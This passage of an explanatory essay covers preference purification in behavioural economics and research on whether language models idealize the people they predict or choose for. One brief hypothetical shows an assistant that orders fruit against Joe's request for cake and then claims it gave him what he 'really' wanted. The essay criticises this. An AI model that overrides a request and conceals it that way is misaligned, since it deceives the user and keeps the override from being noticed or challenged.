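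*The Effect of Framing on when Choices are Mistakes* gives two possible explanations for such violations: a blurred perception of probabilities, or a true preference such as avoiding regret. Suppose Martin's *v* is 1.3. If his violation is an error, he overrates the difference between certainty and a 99 per cent chance. Cumulative prospect theory, a leading model of how people actually choose, represents this by replacing probabilities with decision weights. Suppose Martin gives a 10 per cent chance a weight of 0.19, an 11 per cent chance 0.20 and a 99 per cent chance 0.91. Option B offers a 99 per cent chance of at least $1 million, including a 10 per cent chance of $5 million, so it is worth 0.19 × 1.3 + (0.91 − 0.19) × 1, or about 0.97. Martin takes A, which is worth 1. He also takes D, which is worth about 0.25, over C, which is worth 0.20.

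On the regret reading, Martin understands the odds perfectly but would find it very painful to turn down a certain million and end up with nothing. Suppose that outcome is worth −3 to him instead of 0. Option B is then worth 0.13 + 0.89 − 0.03 = 0.99, which is less than A's value of 1, so he takes A. Neither C nor D involves turning down a certain prize, so regret doesn't change their values, and he prefers D at 0.13 to C at 0.11. Both choices maximise his expected utility when the outcomes are described in a way that includes his regret.

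The two readings lead to different advice. Bleichrodt, Pinto-Prades and Wakker proposed a purification method for professionals such as a doctor who is treating an unconscious patient and has only the patient's inconsistent survey answers to go on. The method estimates the patient's values and decision weights, keeps the values, and replaces the weights with the true probabilities. In Martin's case, it gives B a value of 1.02, so the advice is to give up the certain million. If he is avoiding regret, the method has removed something he cares about.

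The ticket table can help distinguish some of these cases. If Martin dreads finding out that the other option would have paid, he faces the same regret with D when one draw settles both options, because ticket 1 would have won $1 million under C. That regret lowers D's value to 0.10, so he should switch to C. If he minds only giving up a certainty, he should stay with D. But he may also stay because he is misjudging the odds, so the interpreter would still have to ask him why.

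Leonard Savage, the American statistician whose theory includes the sure-thing principle, violated that principle himself when he first faced a version of these choices with half the sums. He then set out the tickets and asked himself whether he would exchange a certain prize for a ten-in-eleven chance of one five times as large. He wouldn't, so he switched from the equivalent of D to the equivalent of C, and wrote that he had corrected an error. Infante and colleagues see nothing wrong with this, but they doubt that his particular line of reasoning leads to the one correct answer. In Martin's case, the purification method would have changed the other choice, from A to B.

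### An inner agent without a psychology

Infante and colleagues argue that purification treats a person as a perfectly rational agent with consistent preferences, trapped in a psychological shell that distorts those preferences through inattention, poor calculation and weak will. Economists don't literally believe this, but the method works only if something in the person would produce consistent preferences once these faults were gone.

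Psychology gives little reason to expect that. The psychologist Daniel Kahneman pointed out that consistent choices need a psychological explanation as much as inconsistent ones do, whereas purification explains only the errors. There is also no obvious reason why "System 2", the slow, reflective thinking that some economists might identify with the inner agent, should be able to rank every option by itself. Many psychologists distinguish it from fast, automatic thinking, which evolved earlier and which it seems to assist. People who choose A and D also don't seem to hold false beliefs about the odds. They have just read that the chance of getting nothing is 1 per cent, and would presumably say so if asked. Their decision weights show only that they choose *as if* they believed something else.

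Even perfect reasoning might not produce consistent choices. Infante and colleagues imagine Joe, who takes cake in a cafeteria when the cake is at the front of the counter and fruit when the fruit is. They also imagine SuperReasoner, who has Joe's feelings but unlimited information, intelligence and self-control. SuperReasoner knows exactly how much the fruit would help his health and how much he would enjoy the cake. He may still find that neither is better overall, and then taking whichever is in front violates no principle of reasoning. If rationality did require a fixed ranking, he would have to make one up, and the cafeteria manager could learn nothing from it about what Joe wants.

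This argument succeeds against the assumption that a consistent preference lies behind every inconsistent choice. But we can still identify particular mistakes, as we can with the electricity tariffs.

Daniel Hausman, who coined the term "preference purification", replied that an interpreter can identify a purified preference without imagining an inner agent. Suppose Joe generally cares about his health and appearance, and deeply regrets his occasional sugar binges. Hausman thinks these facts are enough to show that Joe values health more than sweets, and so would rather have the fruit.

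Infante and colleagues (2016), in *‘On the Econ within’*, answer by adding detail to the story. Their Joe cares about health and appearance, but also about small pleasures, and he thinks spontaneity has a place in life. In the cafeteria, hungry and looking at the cake, he decides this is a moment for pleasure. Later, in front of a mirror and no longer hungry, he regrets it. But if he had brought too little money for the cake and bought fruit instead, he might equally have regretted the fruit while eating it. Asking Joe which situation shows his true self doesn't help, because his answer may depend on the situation he is in when asked.

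Hausman is right that ordinary evidence about a person can support a diagnosis, and Infante and colleagues are right that regret in front of a mirror isn't enough, though their Joe is different from Hausman's. An interpreter can find out which Joe it has by asking him at several times, including when he is hungry. If he says he doesn't want to be eating cake even as he reaches for it, the mirror can't have produced that answer.

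### Coherence and its limits

A later defence of purification doesn't rely on the inner agent. It defines a person's purified preferences as those they would have if their attitudes fitted together, with as few changes as possible to the attitudes they actually hold. Philosophers call this coherence *structural rationality*, and it doesn't depend on how anyone's mind works. Suppose Joe intends to stay healthy, believes that this requires choosing fruit over cake, and knows that the choice is his. If he also intends to eat cake, that intention conflicts with his other attitudes, and replacing it with an intention to eat fruit makes them fit together.

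This answers the objection from psychology, because someone can fall short of a standard without having an inner self that meets it. But there is often more than one way to make someone's attitudes coherent. Joe could also drop his intention to stay healthy, and someone who chose A and D could change either choice. The defence's suggested tiebreaker is widely shared views about what is good for people, such as the view that health is good for them. These views carry less weight than a coherent person's own preferences, so someone who coherently prefers cake still gets cake. When someone's attitudes conflict, though, the tiebreaker adds an aim that sensible people have, which is a mild form of over-charitable interpretation.

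*Preference purification in behavioural welfare economics* presents the difficulty as an impossibility result. It examines four assumptions that economists use to define welfare, which are roughly that a person's own preferences determine what is good for them, that their choices don't vary with context, that what is good for them doesn't vary with context, and that their choices are authoritative. When choices do vary with context, economists have to rely on one of the last two assumptions to work out what people really prefer. Purification assumes that what is good for a person doesn't vary with context, which is hard to justify for people whose behaviour keeps changing. The paper concludes that there might be no general way to infer true preferences from incoherent choices. An interpreter who knows one person well may still be able to do it in a particular case.

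Thoma (2020), in *On the Possibility of an Anti-Paternalist Behavioural Welfare Economics*, describes a dilemma. If purified preferences already exist in people's minds, every inconsistent choice is due to weakness of will, which is implausible for people who choose A and D. If they are only what people would prefer in better conditions, they may not be those people's own. For example, someone who already knew everything in print might not want to read, but we can't infer from this whether a curious person wants a book now.

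Thoma proposes judging choices against people's desires about the features of their options, such as taste, healthiness and cost. A choice can then be mistaken by the person's own standards even if they have no complete ranking of the options. The economist Douglas Bernheim suggests calling a choice a mistake when the person misunderstood the options in a way that conflicts with information available to them, and would otherwise have chosen differently. After excluding such mistakes, Bernheim and his colleague Antonio Rangel count one option as better than another only if the person never chooses the second when the first is available. If the remaining choices conflict, they leave open which option is better.

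This is more useful to an interpreter than full purification, because it corrects mistakes when there is good evidence that they are mistakes, and it doesn't invent a ranking of Joe's cake and fruit. It often gives no answer, but in some cases no answer exists. Thoma also questions whether we should correct mistakes at all. If we defer to people when they are wrong about what is good for them, it isn't clear why we shouldn't also defer to them when they are wrong about how to get it.

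Thoma (2026) argues in *The precision fallacy* that even if people ought to follow expected utility theory, they may not have precise preferences for an economist to find. For example, someone choosing between three flats at the same rent might prefer whichever has more advantages.

| Flat | Size | Commute | Distance from nature |
|---|---|---|---|
| Birch Street | small | medium | close |
| Station Road | medium | short | far |
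| Hill Lane | large | long | medium |

Someone choosing between three homes might prefer Station Road to Birch Street for size and commute, Hill Lane to Station Road for size and nature, and Birch Street to Hill Lane for commute and nature. An estate agent who charged a fee for each switch could collect fees indefinitely. That is a good reason to settle on a ranking, but the person's desires may not determine which one. Thoma suspects that the Allais choices are often like this. A person can become consistent by taking more risk or by taking less, and there may be no fact about which better reflects their desires.

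### Speaking for someone's real self

In his 1958 lecture *Two Concepts of Liberty*, the philosopher Isaiah Berlin warned about the political uses of dividing a person into a higher, rational self and a lower, impulsive one. Once someone else claims to know what the higher self wants, they can easily ignore what people actually wish for, and even bully them, in the name of their "real" selves. Berlin accepted that coercing people for their own good may sometimes be right, but he objected to the further claim that this isn't coercion because their real selves have agreed to it.

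Someone can accept preference purification without endorsing coercion. Hausman supports it as a way of measuring welfare but has serious reservations about nudges, because they can bypass a person's control over their own choices. But Berlin's warning applies even to small matters. If an assistant orders fruit when Joe asked for cake, it should tell him it went against his request. Claiming that it ordered what he really wanted would make the override harder for him to notice and challenge.

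### Letting people revise their choices

An interpreter who can't identify a mistake by theory alone can let the person decide. The psychologists Paul Slovic and Amos Tversky tried this in 1974 with 29 people and a version of the Allais choices. People who had broken the sure-thing principle read Savage's case for it, those who had followed it read Allais's case for breaking it, and then everyone chose again. Breaking the principle remained the most common pattern, which suggests that many people do so deliberately, though the sample was small and the money was imaginary.

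A later experiment repeated the test with 147 people who could win real money. At first, 60 of them broke the principle. After reading Savage's argument, 32 of the 60 changed to following it. Of the 87 who had followed it, 33 changed to breaking it after reading Allais's argument. Although 65 people switched, the number breaking the principle rose only from 60 to 61. Of those 61, 50 made the choices Allais had defended and 11 broke the principle in the opposite direction, which neither argument supported.

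Nielsen and Rehbeck got results more favourable to Savage with a different method. Nielsen and Rehbeck (2022), in *When Choices Are Mistakes*, studied 110 people, mostly undergraduates, in three stages:

1. Participants read general rules in which coloured circles stood for unknown lotteries. One rule was that if you choose red over blue and blue over green, you will choose red over green. For each rule, they decided whether to let it make a choice for them or to choose for themselves.
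2. They made 33 choices between lotteries, designed to tempt people into breaking the rules.
3. They saw each conflict between a rule they had accepted and the lotteries they had chosen. They could change the lottery choices, drop the rule, do both, or leave the conflict alone.

Any of these decisions could determine participants' pay. About 85 per cent of participants accepted each rule, but those who accepted a rule broke it about as often as those who didn't accept it. When participants saw a conflict between their lottery choices and a rule they had accepted, they changed their choices to fit the rule in 47 per cent of cases, dropped the rule in 13 per cent, and left the conflict as it was in 37 per cent. Nielsen and Rehbeck interpret the choices that participants changed as mistakes, but do not conclude that breaking these rules is always a mistake.

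Results for the independence rule, which the Allais choices break, differed from the average. People changed their lottery choices in only 34 per cent of conflicts and dropped the rule in 16 per cent. An interpreter who "corrected" all such choices would therefore go beyond what most of these people did themselves.

Benjamin, Fontana and Kimball (2020), in *Reconsidering Risk Aversion*, also showed people their inconsistent choices and let them reconsider. The participants were 596 Cornell students making hypothetical retirement investments. On average, their reconsidered choices were more consistent with almost all the rules tested.

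### Whether reflection finds a preference or makes one

Participants might accept a rule or an argument just to please the experimenter. Nielsen and Rehbeck checked for this by also offering the opposite of each rule, such as choosing green over red after choosing red over blue and blue over green. Only about 10 per cent accepted these, so participants weren't just agreeing to everything. In the repeat of Slovic and Tversky's test, 53 per cent of those who read Savage's argument did as it recommended, compared with 36 per cent of those who read Allais's. If participants had only been obeying, the two arguments should have been about equally successful. In a related experiment, showing people both arguments instead of only the opposing one made no difference to whether they switched.

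These checks make simple obedience unlikely, but they don't show that the revised preference was there all along. A sensible-sounding rule about coloured circles may appeal to people because it leaves out everything that might make them want an exception, such as the thought of losing a guaranteed million. In their final stage, Nielsen and Rehbeck also explained which choice the rule implied but gave no argument for keeping the original one. That omission matters because, in the test with 147 people, Savage's argument alone would have revealed 32 apparent mistakes among the people who broke the principle but missed the 33 people whose agreement with it was just as easy to change.

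Nielsen and Rehbeck also ran a shorter online experiment, in which people who did worse on a test of resisting intuitive but wrong answers were more likely to change their choices to follow the rule. Those who made this change decided very quickly. They may have felt strongly about the rule, as Nielsen and Rehbeck suggest, or accepted the correction without much thought.

A revised choice is therefore better evidence of what a person wants from now on than of what they wanted before. If Savage now wants to follow his principle, an assistant should help him follow it, whether he already had that wish or formed it while looking at the tickets. It shouldn't conclude that he never cared about certainty, or that someone else who makes the same choices would revise them too. The evidence is stronger if the person has seen the best argument on each side and gives the same answer a week later, when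 asked in different words and without the arguments.

### Commitment devices

People with self-control problems can also reveal their aims by restricting themselves in advance. In *Tying Odysseus to the Mast* (2006), Ashraf, Karlan and Yin offered customers of a Philippine bank a savings account that locked their money away until a date or an amount they had chosen. It paid no extra interest, yet 28 per cent accepted. Women whose survey answers suggested more impatience about the present than about the future were especially likely to accept. In *Put Your Money Where Your Butt Is* (2010), Giné, Karlan and Zinman offered Filipino smokers an account whose balance they would lose if they failed a nicotine test six months later. Only 11 per cent signed up.

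Refusing a commitment device is weak evidence of any aim, so the refusal of the other 89 per cent doesn't show that they wanted to go on smoking. Some may have expected to quit without help, just as a naive Dana expects to exercise. Others may have wanted to quit but expected to fail and lose their money.

Accepting a commitment contract is better evidence, though many gym members in Carrera and colleagues' study also accepted contracts that rewarded them for coming *less* often. Nielsen and Rehbeck's experiment made a similar check by offering people the opposites of its rules, and far fewer accepted those. An interpreter should therefore give less weight to a signed gym contract than to a rule someone endorsed in that experiment. A commitment is more convincing if the person renews it after living with it and learning its drawbacks.

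### A procedure for sorting odd choices

Suppose Hanna keeps buying extended warranties. She has just paid £40 to insure a pair of £200 headphones that have a 5 per cent chance of breaking during the cover, so the expected payout is £10. Her assistant has to decide whether to buy warranties for her in future. Her purchase could belong in any of five categories, each of which needs its own evidence:

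1. False belief. Hanna thinks a third of such headphones break, which would make the cover worth about £67. The evidence is that she holds this belief and would decline the warranty after learning the true figure. If she hears the figure and still buys, the belief wasn't her reason.
2. Slip. The website had already ticked the box and she didn't notice. The evidence is that this purchase doesn't fit her others, something in the situation explains it, and she cancels as soon as she sees the receipt, without anyone having to persuade her.
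3. Temptation she disowns. She buys when the checkout page shows pictures of broken headphones and a countdown. The evidence is that she objects to these purchases in several situations, preferably including the checkout itself, and asks for help in stopping them. Regret the next morning isn't enough, for the same reason that Joe's regret in front of the mirror isn't.
4. Endorsed oddity. She knows the odds and the price, but would hate to replace something she could have insured. The evidence is that she stands by the purchase after hearing the best case against it, and again on another day. It helps if the same dislike explains other choices, such as paying extra for refundable train tickets. Her reason doesn't have to appeal to anyone else.
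5. Undecided. She buys when the page offers to "protect your purchase" and declines when it lists the warranty as an extra charge. The evidence is that her answer keeps changing even after she has seen the facts and both descriptions, and she doesn't consider either answer more her own.

The assistant should first check for the false belief and the slip, because it can do so by telling Hanna the failure rate and showing her the receipt, which leaves the decision with her. Hanna may both overestimate the failure rate and dislike regret, in which case correcting the figure will show whether she would still pay £40 to avoid regret.

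The assistant needs the strongest evidence to diagnose temptation, because no other diagnosis could justify refusing what Hanna asks for at the time. Even then, the assistant should go no further than the restriction she has set. If she asked it to wait a day before buying any warranty, it should wait a day and then buy the warranty if she still wants it.

The assistant also has to work out whether Hanna is undecided or it has too little evidence of her preference. If it has seen only one purchase, it should find out more before categorizing her. If she is undecided, further questions may push her toward a preference, especially if they all mention the £10. In that case, the assistant can describe the warranty neutrally each time and let her choose, or ask whether she would like a standing rule that she can change later.

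## Checking what language models presume about the people they serve

Most AI assistants now run on large language models, which learn from text. The designer of a preference-learning algorithm has to specify how common temptation is, but nobody specifies a language model's assumptions about people. Researchers infer these assumptions by having a model predict people's choices and comparing the predictions with what people did. In 2024, models that reasoned before answering predicted choices far closer to the textbook ideal than people's actual choices were. Newer models still do this in some tasks but not in others, so anyone who builds or relies on an assistant has to test it on the kind of decision it will make.

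### Predicting which gamble people will take

In *Large Language Models Assume People Are More Rational Than We Really Are*, Liu, Geng and colleagues (2025) tested five models on 9,831 problems, such as a choice between $5 for certain and a 50 per cent chance of $10. At least 15 people had already answered each problem. The researchers compared the models' predictions with people's choices and with a benchmark that always picks the gamble with the higher *expected value*, or average payout. The work first appeared in 2024, and much more capable models have since replaced all five.

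The table gives the results for models that reasoned step by step. A correlation of 1 means two sets of numbers rise and fall together perfectly, and 0 means they are unrelated.

| Who chose or predicted | Correlation with the expected-value benchmark | Correlation with people's choices |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B | 0.57 | 0.46 |
| Llama-3-70B | 0.80 | 0.62 |
| Claude 3 Opus | 0.76 | 0.58 |
| GPT-4-Turbo | 0.93 | 0.64 |
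| GPT-4o | 0.94 | 0.61 |
| The people themselves | 0.48 | |

A model that presumes people choose rationally would predict that Hanna declines her £40 warranty, since its expected payout is £10. GPT-4o came much closer to the benchmark than Llama-3-70B, but was no better at predicting people's choices. When the researchers asked GPT-4o to predict monkeys' choices instead, its predictions were less rational and closer to what the people had chosen.

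The correlation of 0.48 makes people look more irrational than they are. Suppose that 95 per cent of people take the better gamble when it is much better, and 55 per cent when it is only slightly better. If half the problems are of each kind, people's choices have a correlation of only about 0.78 with the benchmark, even though a majority takes the better gamble in every problem. But this effect can't easily explain a correlation as low as 0.48, and it doesn't explain why GPT-4o's predictions fitted the benchmark so much better than they fitted people's actual choices.

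Reasoning made the predictions too rational, but it also helped them match people's choices. When GPT-4o answered without reasoning first, its predictions had a correlation of only 0.28 with the benchmark and 0.48 with people's choices. GPT-4-Turbo's immediate answers sometimes seemed not to depend on the probabilities at all. People do respond to expected value to some extent, so a model that calculates it will predict their choices better than one that doesn't. Its error is to predict that people will make the same calculation and act on it every time.

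### An error that human raters share

Liu and colleagues also tested the models on inferring what someone likes. The models ranked 47 choices between groups of sweets by how strongly each choice suggested that the person liked a particular sweet, X. For example, taking X instead of A and B together is stronger evidence of liking X than taking X when nothing else is on offer. GPT-4o's ranking, with reasoning, had a correlation of 0.97 with the ranking from people who had done the same task in an earlier psychology study.

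People's rankings had a correlation of 0.98 with those of a model that assumes noisy rationality and applies Bayes' rule. When the items were electric shocks instead of sweets, people's rankings differed more from that model's, and so did GPT-4o's. With the shocks, GPT-4o's ranking had a correlation of 0.87 with people's and at most 0.74 with those of the rational models.

The agreement shows that people and GPT-4o drew similar conclusions from a bare record of choices. It can't show that either was right, because the choosers were hypothetical and had no tastes to check. This similarity is a problem for anyone who relies on human ratings to catch a model's mistakes. Suppose Dana's assistant concludes from her unused gym membership that she enjoys being a member. A rater who sees only the purchases may well find that sensible and approve, and developers who train the model on such ratings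 then reward the misreading.

Raters will sometimes catch the model's error. In Evans and colleagues' experiments, people readily explained a stop for a donut as temptation when they had reason to think the walker preferred the café. Raters are most likely to share the error when they know little about the person and see nothing odd in the choice.

Liu and colleagues didn't ask people to predict the gambles, so nobody knows whether human predictions would have been as far off as GPT-4o's. They cite an earlier finding that suggests people err in the same direction. Cautious people expected others to be cautious too, but less so, and people drawn to risk expected others to be less drawn to it, so both groups expected others to be closer to the expected-value benchmark than they were themselves.

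### Base models and post-trained models

A *base model* is a language model trained only to predict the next word of a text. *Post-training* turns it into an assistant, using example answers, human ratings and, for reasoning models, problems with correct answers. Much of a base model's training text shows people behaving badly or foolishly, so it is reasonable to ask whether post-training makes the model's picture of people too flattering.

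*Alignment Makes Language Models Normative, Not Descriptive* (Shapira, Tennenholtz and Reichart, 2026) compared 120 base models with post-trained models from the same developers on how well they predicted 10,050 decisions people had made in games lasting several rounds. Players divided a shrinking sum of money, haggled over a price, bought from a seller who might lie about quality, or played repeated games such as the Prisoner's Dilemma, in which each player gains by betraying the other but both lose if both do it. The researchers gave each model the rules and the history so far, then recorded the probabilities it assigned to answers such as "accept" and "reject". The base model predicted people better in 213 of the 235 comparisons that remained after the researchers excluded unreliable predictions and pairs in which both models predicted poorly.

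The result reversed when the players had no history. Post-trained models won for 57 of 71 pairs on games played once, and for 62 of 90 pairs on choices between lotteries. The same reversal appeared within the longer games. In the first round of bargaining, post-trained models won 61 comparisons and base models won 32, but from the second round on, base models won 82 and post-trained models won 4.

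Shapira and colleagues think that post-training shifts a model's predictions towards behaviour that human raters approve of, which tends to be fair and cooperative. In a single round of a game, people often behave much as theory recommends. Over several rounds they bluff, bear grudges and retaliate, which raters are less likely to endorse. The idealized person here is well behaved, not necessarily good at arithmetic. If a tenant wants to refuse any further compromise after a landlord has broken three promises, an assistant with this presumption might draft a conciliatory reply instead.

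Instructing the models to play a selfish or emotional person didn't remove the base models' lead. The test was limited to models with downloadable weights, because companies rarely release the base versions of their commercial models. Another limitation is that the players' opponents were also language models, although the players didn't know this for certain.

### Why post-trained models can win on lotteries and still be too rational

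Liu and colleagues found that models expect people to be too rational in gambles, while Shapira and colleagues found that post-training improves predictions of very similar choices. Both can be true, because Shapira and colleagues compared two versions of a model, and the more accurate version can still expect too much rationality. For example, if 70 per cent of people choose the better lottery, a base model that predicts 50 per cent is wrong by 20 points, while a post-trained model that predicts 85 per cent is wrong by 15 but overestimates how many people choose the better lottery.

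The studies also obtained their predictions differently. Liu and colleagues found the excess of rationality when post-trained models reasoned step by step. Shapira and colleagues took probabilities from the models without any reasoning, and Liu and colleagues had found GPT-4o far from rational in those conditions. When reasoning brought GPT-4o closer to the rational benchmark, it predicted people better, which fits the finding that more textbook-like predictions help with lotteries.

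A much larger comparison suggests that post-training also makes models worse at predicting people outside long games. *Post-training makes large language models less human-like* (Binz, Akata and colleagues, 2026) draws on nearly 26 million responses from 208,021 participants in psychology experiments. Base models predicted the responses better than their post-trained versions in almost every comparison. The difference was small on average but grew with newer releases, rising in the Qwen family from 0.02 standard deviations in the second generation to 0.16 in version 3.5. It was among the largest for reasoning tasks, where people make systematic errors and post-training rewards correct answers.

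Binz and colleagues found that predictions got worse in every type of experiment, whereas Shapira and colleagues found that they improved for lotteries. Different scoring methods may explain part of the disagreement. Binz and colleagues scored each model by the probability it gave to what each person actually did, which heavily penalizes confident wrong predictions. Shapira and colleagues used correlations, which can be high even if every prediction is too extreme. However, Binz and colleagues checked whether overconfidence alone could explain their result and concluded that it couldn't.

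Few users could switch to a base model, since it isn't built to follow instructions. Binz and colleagues found that giving a model details about a person, such as age, nationality, education and questionnaire results, hardly changed its predictions of that individual. Training a model further on people's actual choices did improve its predictions, even on new tasks, so post-training needn't make them worse.

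### Results from newer models

Many recent experiments measure what models choose for themselves. In *The psychophysics of affect in large language models* (2026), GPT-5.2 chose a gamble over a sure amount in 99 per cent of trials when the gamble had the higher expected value and in 3 per cent when it had the lower. The older GPT-4o-mini chose the gamble in 83 and 54 per cent of trials, respectively. In *Sparks of Rationality*, Tak, Banayeeanzade and colleagues (2026) found that letting models reason before answering moved their choices towards expected value, and that reasoning models chose this way when given no goal. In a small Qwen model, they found little sign of *loss aversion*, people's tendency to weigh losses more heavily than equal gains.

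A model's own choices are only weak evidence of what it expects from people, just as a chess master's moves don't show whether the master can predict a beginner's. The model's choices matter more when it is an assistant that knows little about its principal but has to choose for them anyway. If it then falls back on its own habits, it will invest a cautious saver's money as if the saver cared only about the average return.

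Newer models aren't consistently rational either. Sun, Shleifer and Belinkov (2026), in *Do LLMs Choose Like Humans?*, had 12 models, including GPT 5.4 and Gemini 3.5 Flash, choose between standard and premium versions of products. The average model was more than twice as likely to choose the premium version when a cue suggested shopping for pleasure, such as having just earned a small reward, as when it suggested a routine purchase. People's choices shift in the same direction, according to the theory the researchers tested, because they start to care more about quality and less about price. The models showed both changes in only 26 per cent of the combinations of model and cue that the researchers could analyse. If someone mentions having finished a big project and then asks for jam, an assistant may buy the expensive jar, as the person might have, but without weighing price and quality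 as the person would.

Direct evidence about what newer models expect from people is mixed. Kim (2025), in *LLMs Position Themselves as More Rational Than Humans*, had 28 models play a game where everyone guesses a number from 0 to 100 and whoever is closest to two thirds of the average wins. If all the players reason perfectly and know that the others do too, everyone guesses 0. People usually guess between about 22 and 33. When the models expected human opponents, 21 of them typically guessed about 20, which is the winning guess if the average is 30. Against other AI models, their typical guess was 0. So most of the models didn't treat people as perfectly rational, and their estimate of people was realistic. But researchers have used this game for three decades, so the models may have learned from published results what people usually guess.

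The results were different for less familiar games. In *Evaluating Language Models' Evaluations of Games* (Collins, Zhang and colleagues, 2025), people and models judged how 121 mostly new board games would turn out, before anyone had played them. Judgments from OpenAI's GPT-5 were closer to the mathematically best answer than those from its earlier o3, but further from those of the people, who were all novices. The researchers could instruct o3 to approach the best answer, but had more trouble getting GPT-5 to judge like a novice. *LLM Agents as Static Level-k Players in Behavioural Games* (2026) similarly reports that models above a certain size reason towards perfectly rational play, rather than departing from it as people typically do.

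These experiments mostly concern people in general, but an assistant serves one person at a time. *Digital Twins are Funhouse Mirrors* (Peng, Gui and colleagues, 2025) tested "digital twins", language models that answered as particular people when given those people's replies to more than 500 questions. Over 19 new studies, the twins' average accuracy was 0.748 on a scale where 1 is perfect. The same model scored 0.734 with no personal information and 0.746 with only facts such as age, sex and income, while random answers scored 0.629. For a typical question, the correlation between people's answers and their twins' was only about 0.20. Peng and colleagues list five distortions, including excessive rationality and stereotyping, in which the twin's answers reflect the person's demographic group more than the person. An assistant can therefore misjudge its principal by stereotyping them, even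 if it doesn't treat them as more rational than they are.

The errors can also change direction depending on what the agent knows about the person. Matz, Klugescheid and colleagues (2025), in *The Basic B**** Effect*, had AI agents choose films, books and podcasts for 348 people who had also chosen for themselves. An agent with no personal information chose much more popular titles than the people did. An agent with a summary of the person's past ChatGPT conversations chose less popular titles than the person did, and its choices covered a narrower range. It seems to have treated people's tastes as more consistent than they were, which is another way of idealizing someone.

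### Choosing for people from their choices or their descriptions

Ellis and Huang (2026), in *Should I State or Should I Show?*, tested how well an AI agent chooses for individuals when their money is at stake. They recruited American adults online and analysed the results of 267. The agents ran on Claude Opus 4.5, one of the leading models at the time. Each person went through the following steps:

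1. They chose between two lotteries in 13 pairs. Two pairs were easy, five were hard, and six tested for inconsistencies like those in the Allais choices.
2. They described their preferences in their own words for an AI agent. They could look back at their choices and had to spend at least a minute on this.
3. They decided which agent should choose for them, one that would see their 13 choices or one that would read their description.
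4. They chose in 13 new pairs, without knowing that the researchers would compare these choices with the agents'.

The agent that saw past choices matched 74 per cent of people's new choices, and the agent that read the description matched 71 per cent. An agent with no information about the person matched 65 per cent, so the whole description added only six points. Two past choices were enough to equal the description's score if they came from the hard pairs or the pairs that tested for inconsistency. Two easy choices raised the score only to 68 per cent, presumably because nearly everyone answers easy questions the same way.

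The people's descriptions may have been poor, so the results don't show that Claude misread them. To test this, Ellis and Huang had Claude write a description of each person from the same 13 choices and gave it to a new agent, which matched 73 per cent. This closed most of the gap, so a written description can convey nearly as much as the choices do. Claude's descriptions averaged 1,546 characters, compared with 239 for the people's. People used words such as "highest" and "chance" far more often, while Claude more often used "expected" and "value".

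This makes bad self-description the better explanation for the average gap, although the evidence is less clear for other models. When Ellis and Huang repeated the analysis with GPT-5.4, its own descriptions did no better than the people's, at 71 per cent. But when GPT-5.4 read the descriptions Claude had written, it matched 74 per cent. People may also have left out things that another person would have filled in correctly. The study doesn't test this, since no human readers tried to choose from the descriptions.

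The gap was widest for people whose choices showed Allais-type inconsistencies. Ellis and Huang counted these inconsistencies for each person, from none to four. People with none did about equally well with either agent. Each inconsistency lowered the match by 4.1 points for the agent given a description and by 2.6 points for the agent given past choices. By these estimates, the match for someone with all four would be about 61 per cent with a description and 68 per cent with past choices.

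Ellis and Huang suggest that these people have more complicated preferences, which are harder to put into words. Someone who maximises expected utility has to explain only how much they value different sums, but someone who also cares about certainty has to explain that as well. Carelessness could produce the same pattern. Someone who chose at random would show two of the four inconsistencies on average, would be hard for any agent to predict, and might well write a careless description too. Repeating some of the pairs could help distinguish the two explanations, since a person with an unusual but real preference should give the same answer again.

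People were also bad at telling which agent served them better. Excluding ties, 56 per cent picked the agent that matched more of their choices, which isn't significantly better than chance. This figure probably exaggerates their lack of insight, because the two agents disagreed on only a quarter of the questions. That left about three choices to decide which agent had done better for each person, and with so few, chance has a large effect. People's estimates of the agents' scores are firmer evidence. Those who picked the agent with their description believed on average that it would do better, but it did worse.

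An assistant's developer also has to decide what it should do when a person's description conflicts with their past choices. Given both, Claude followed the description in 67 per cent of conflicts and GPT-5.4 in 49 per cent. Always favouring one or the other wouldn't suit everyone, since the description predicted better for 28 per cent of people and past choices for 46 per cent.

### A check with held-out choices

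Ellis and Huang counted matches, so their scores don't show whether the agents expected people to be more rational than they were. A small change to their method makes it a test for over-charitable interpretation that anyone with a set of real choices can run:

1. Collect choices from the people the assistant will serve, in the kind of decision it will make for them. Mark in advance which option in each choice is the conventional one, such as the gamble with the higher expected value, the healthier meal or the more popular film. Ask a few of the questions twice.
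2. Hold back half of each person's choices. Give the assistant the other half, the person's description or both, and also run it once with no information.
3. For each held-out choice, ask the assistant how likely the person is to take the conventional option.
4. Divide people into conventional and unconventional groups according to the choices that the assistant was allowed to see, and score each group separately.
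5. In each group, compare the average predicted probability of a conventional choice with how often people made one. If the prediction is higher, the assistant is idealizing them. If it is lower, the assistant is expecting quirks they don't have.

Separate scores matter because an average can hide a complete failure with unusual people. Suppose 80 people take the conventional option nine times in ten, and 20 people take it three times in ten. Two assistants try to predict ten held-out choices by each person. One always predicts the conventional option. The other uses each person's past choices, and it wrongly predicts the conventional option as often as it wrongly predicts an unconventional one.

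| | Always predicts the conventional option | Uses past choices |
|---|---|---|
| Match with the 80 conventional people | 90% | 80% |
| Match with the 20 unconventional people | 30% | 70% |
| Match overall | 78% | 78% |
| Conventional choices predicted for the 20 people, who made 60 | 200 | 60 |

The two assistants have the same overall score, but the first ignored everything that makes the 20 people unusual. Zhang, Zhang and Zhao (2025), in *Predicting Effects, Missing Distributions*, found a similar problem when they ran older models through nine experiments on business decisions. The models usually reproduced people's typical biases, but the spread of their answers often didn't match the spread of people's answers.

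The check uses probabilities because single guesses can make a fair assistant look biased. If someone takes the conventional option seven times in ten and the assistant knows nothing else about the problems, its most accurate guess is the conventional option every time, so all its mistakes will idealize the person. An assistant that gives a probability of 70 per cent has understood the person correctly.

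The tester has to group people by the choices the assistant saw. Grouping them by their held-out choices would put some conventional people who happened to choose oddly in the unconventional group. The assistant would then seem to idealize them, even if it had judged them well.

The repeated questions show how predictable each person is. If someone gives the same answer only 75 per cent of the time, no assistant can match nearly all of their choices, and a low score is not evidence that the assistant presumed wrongly. One person's results are also very uncertain. An agent that is right 74 per cent of the time will usually match between 8 and 11 of 13 choices, so someone who tests an assistant on their own choices can detect only a large error. A company can detect smaller errors by pooling results from hundreds of people.

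A second language model can't replace the people. In *Language Models Don't Know What You Want* (2026), four models tried to predict whether researchers would be satisfied with parts of an AI tool's personalized reports. They did no better than they would have by always giving the more common answer. Invented users can still be useful for a preliminary test if their tastes don't follow stereotypes. *APM* (2026) randomly assigns writing-style preferences to users' characteristics, so a model can learn what a user likes only from the conversation. A tester could do the same with choices, for instance by making half of the invented marathon runners love donuts.

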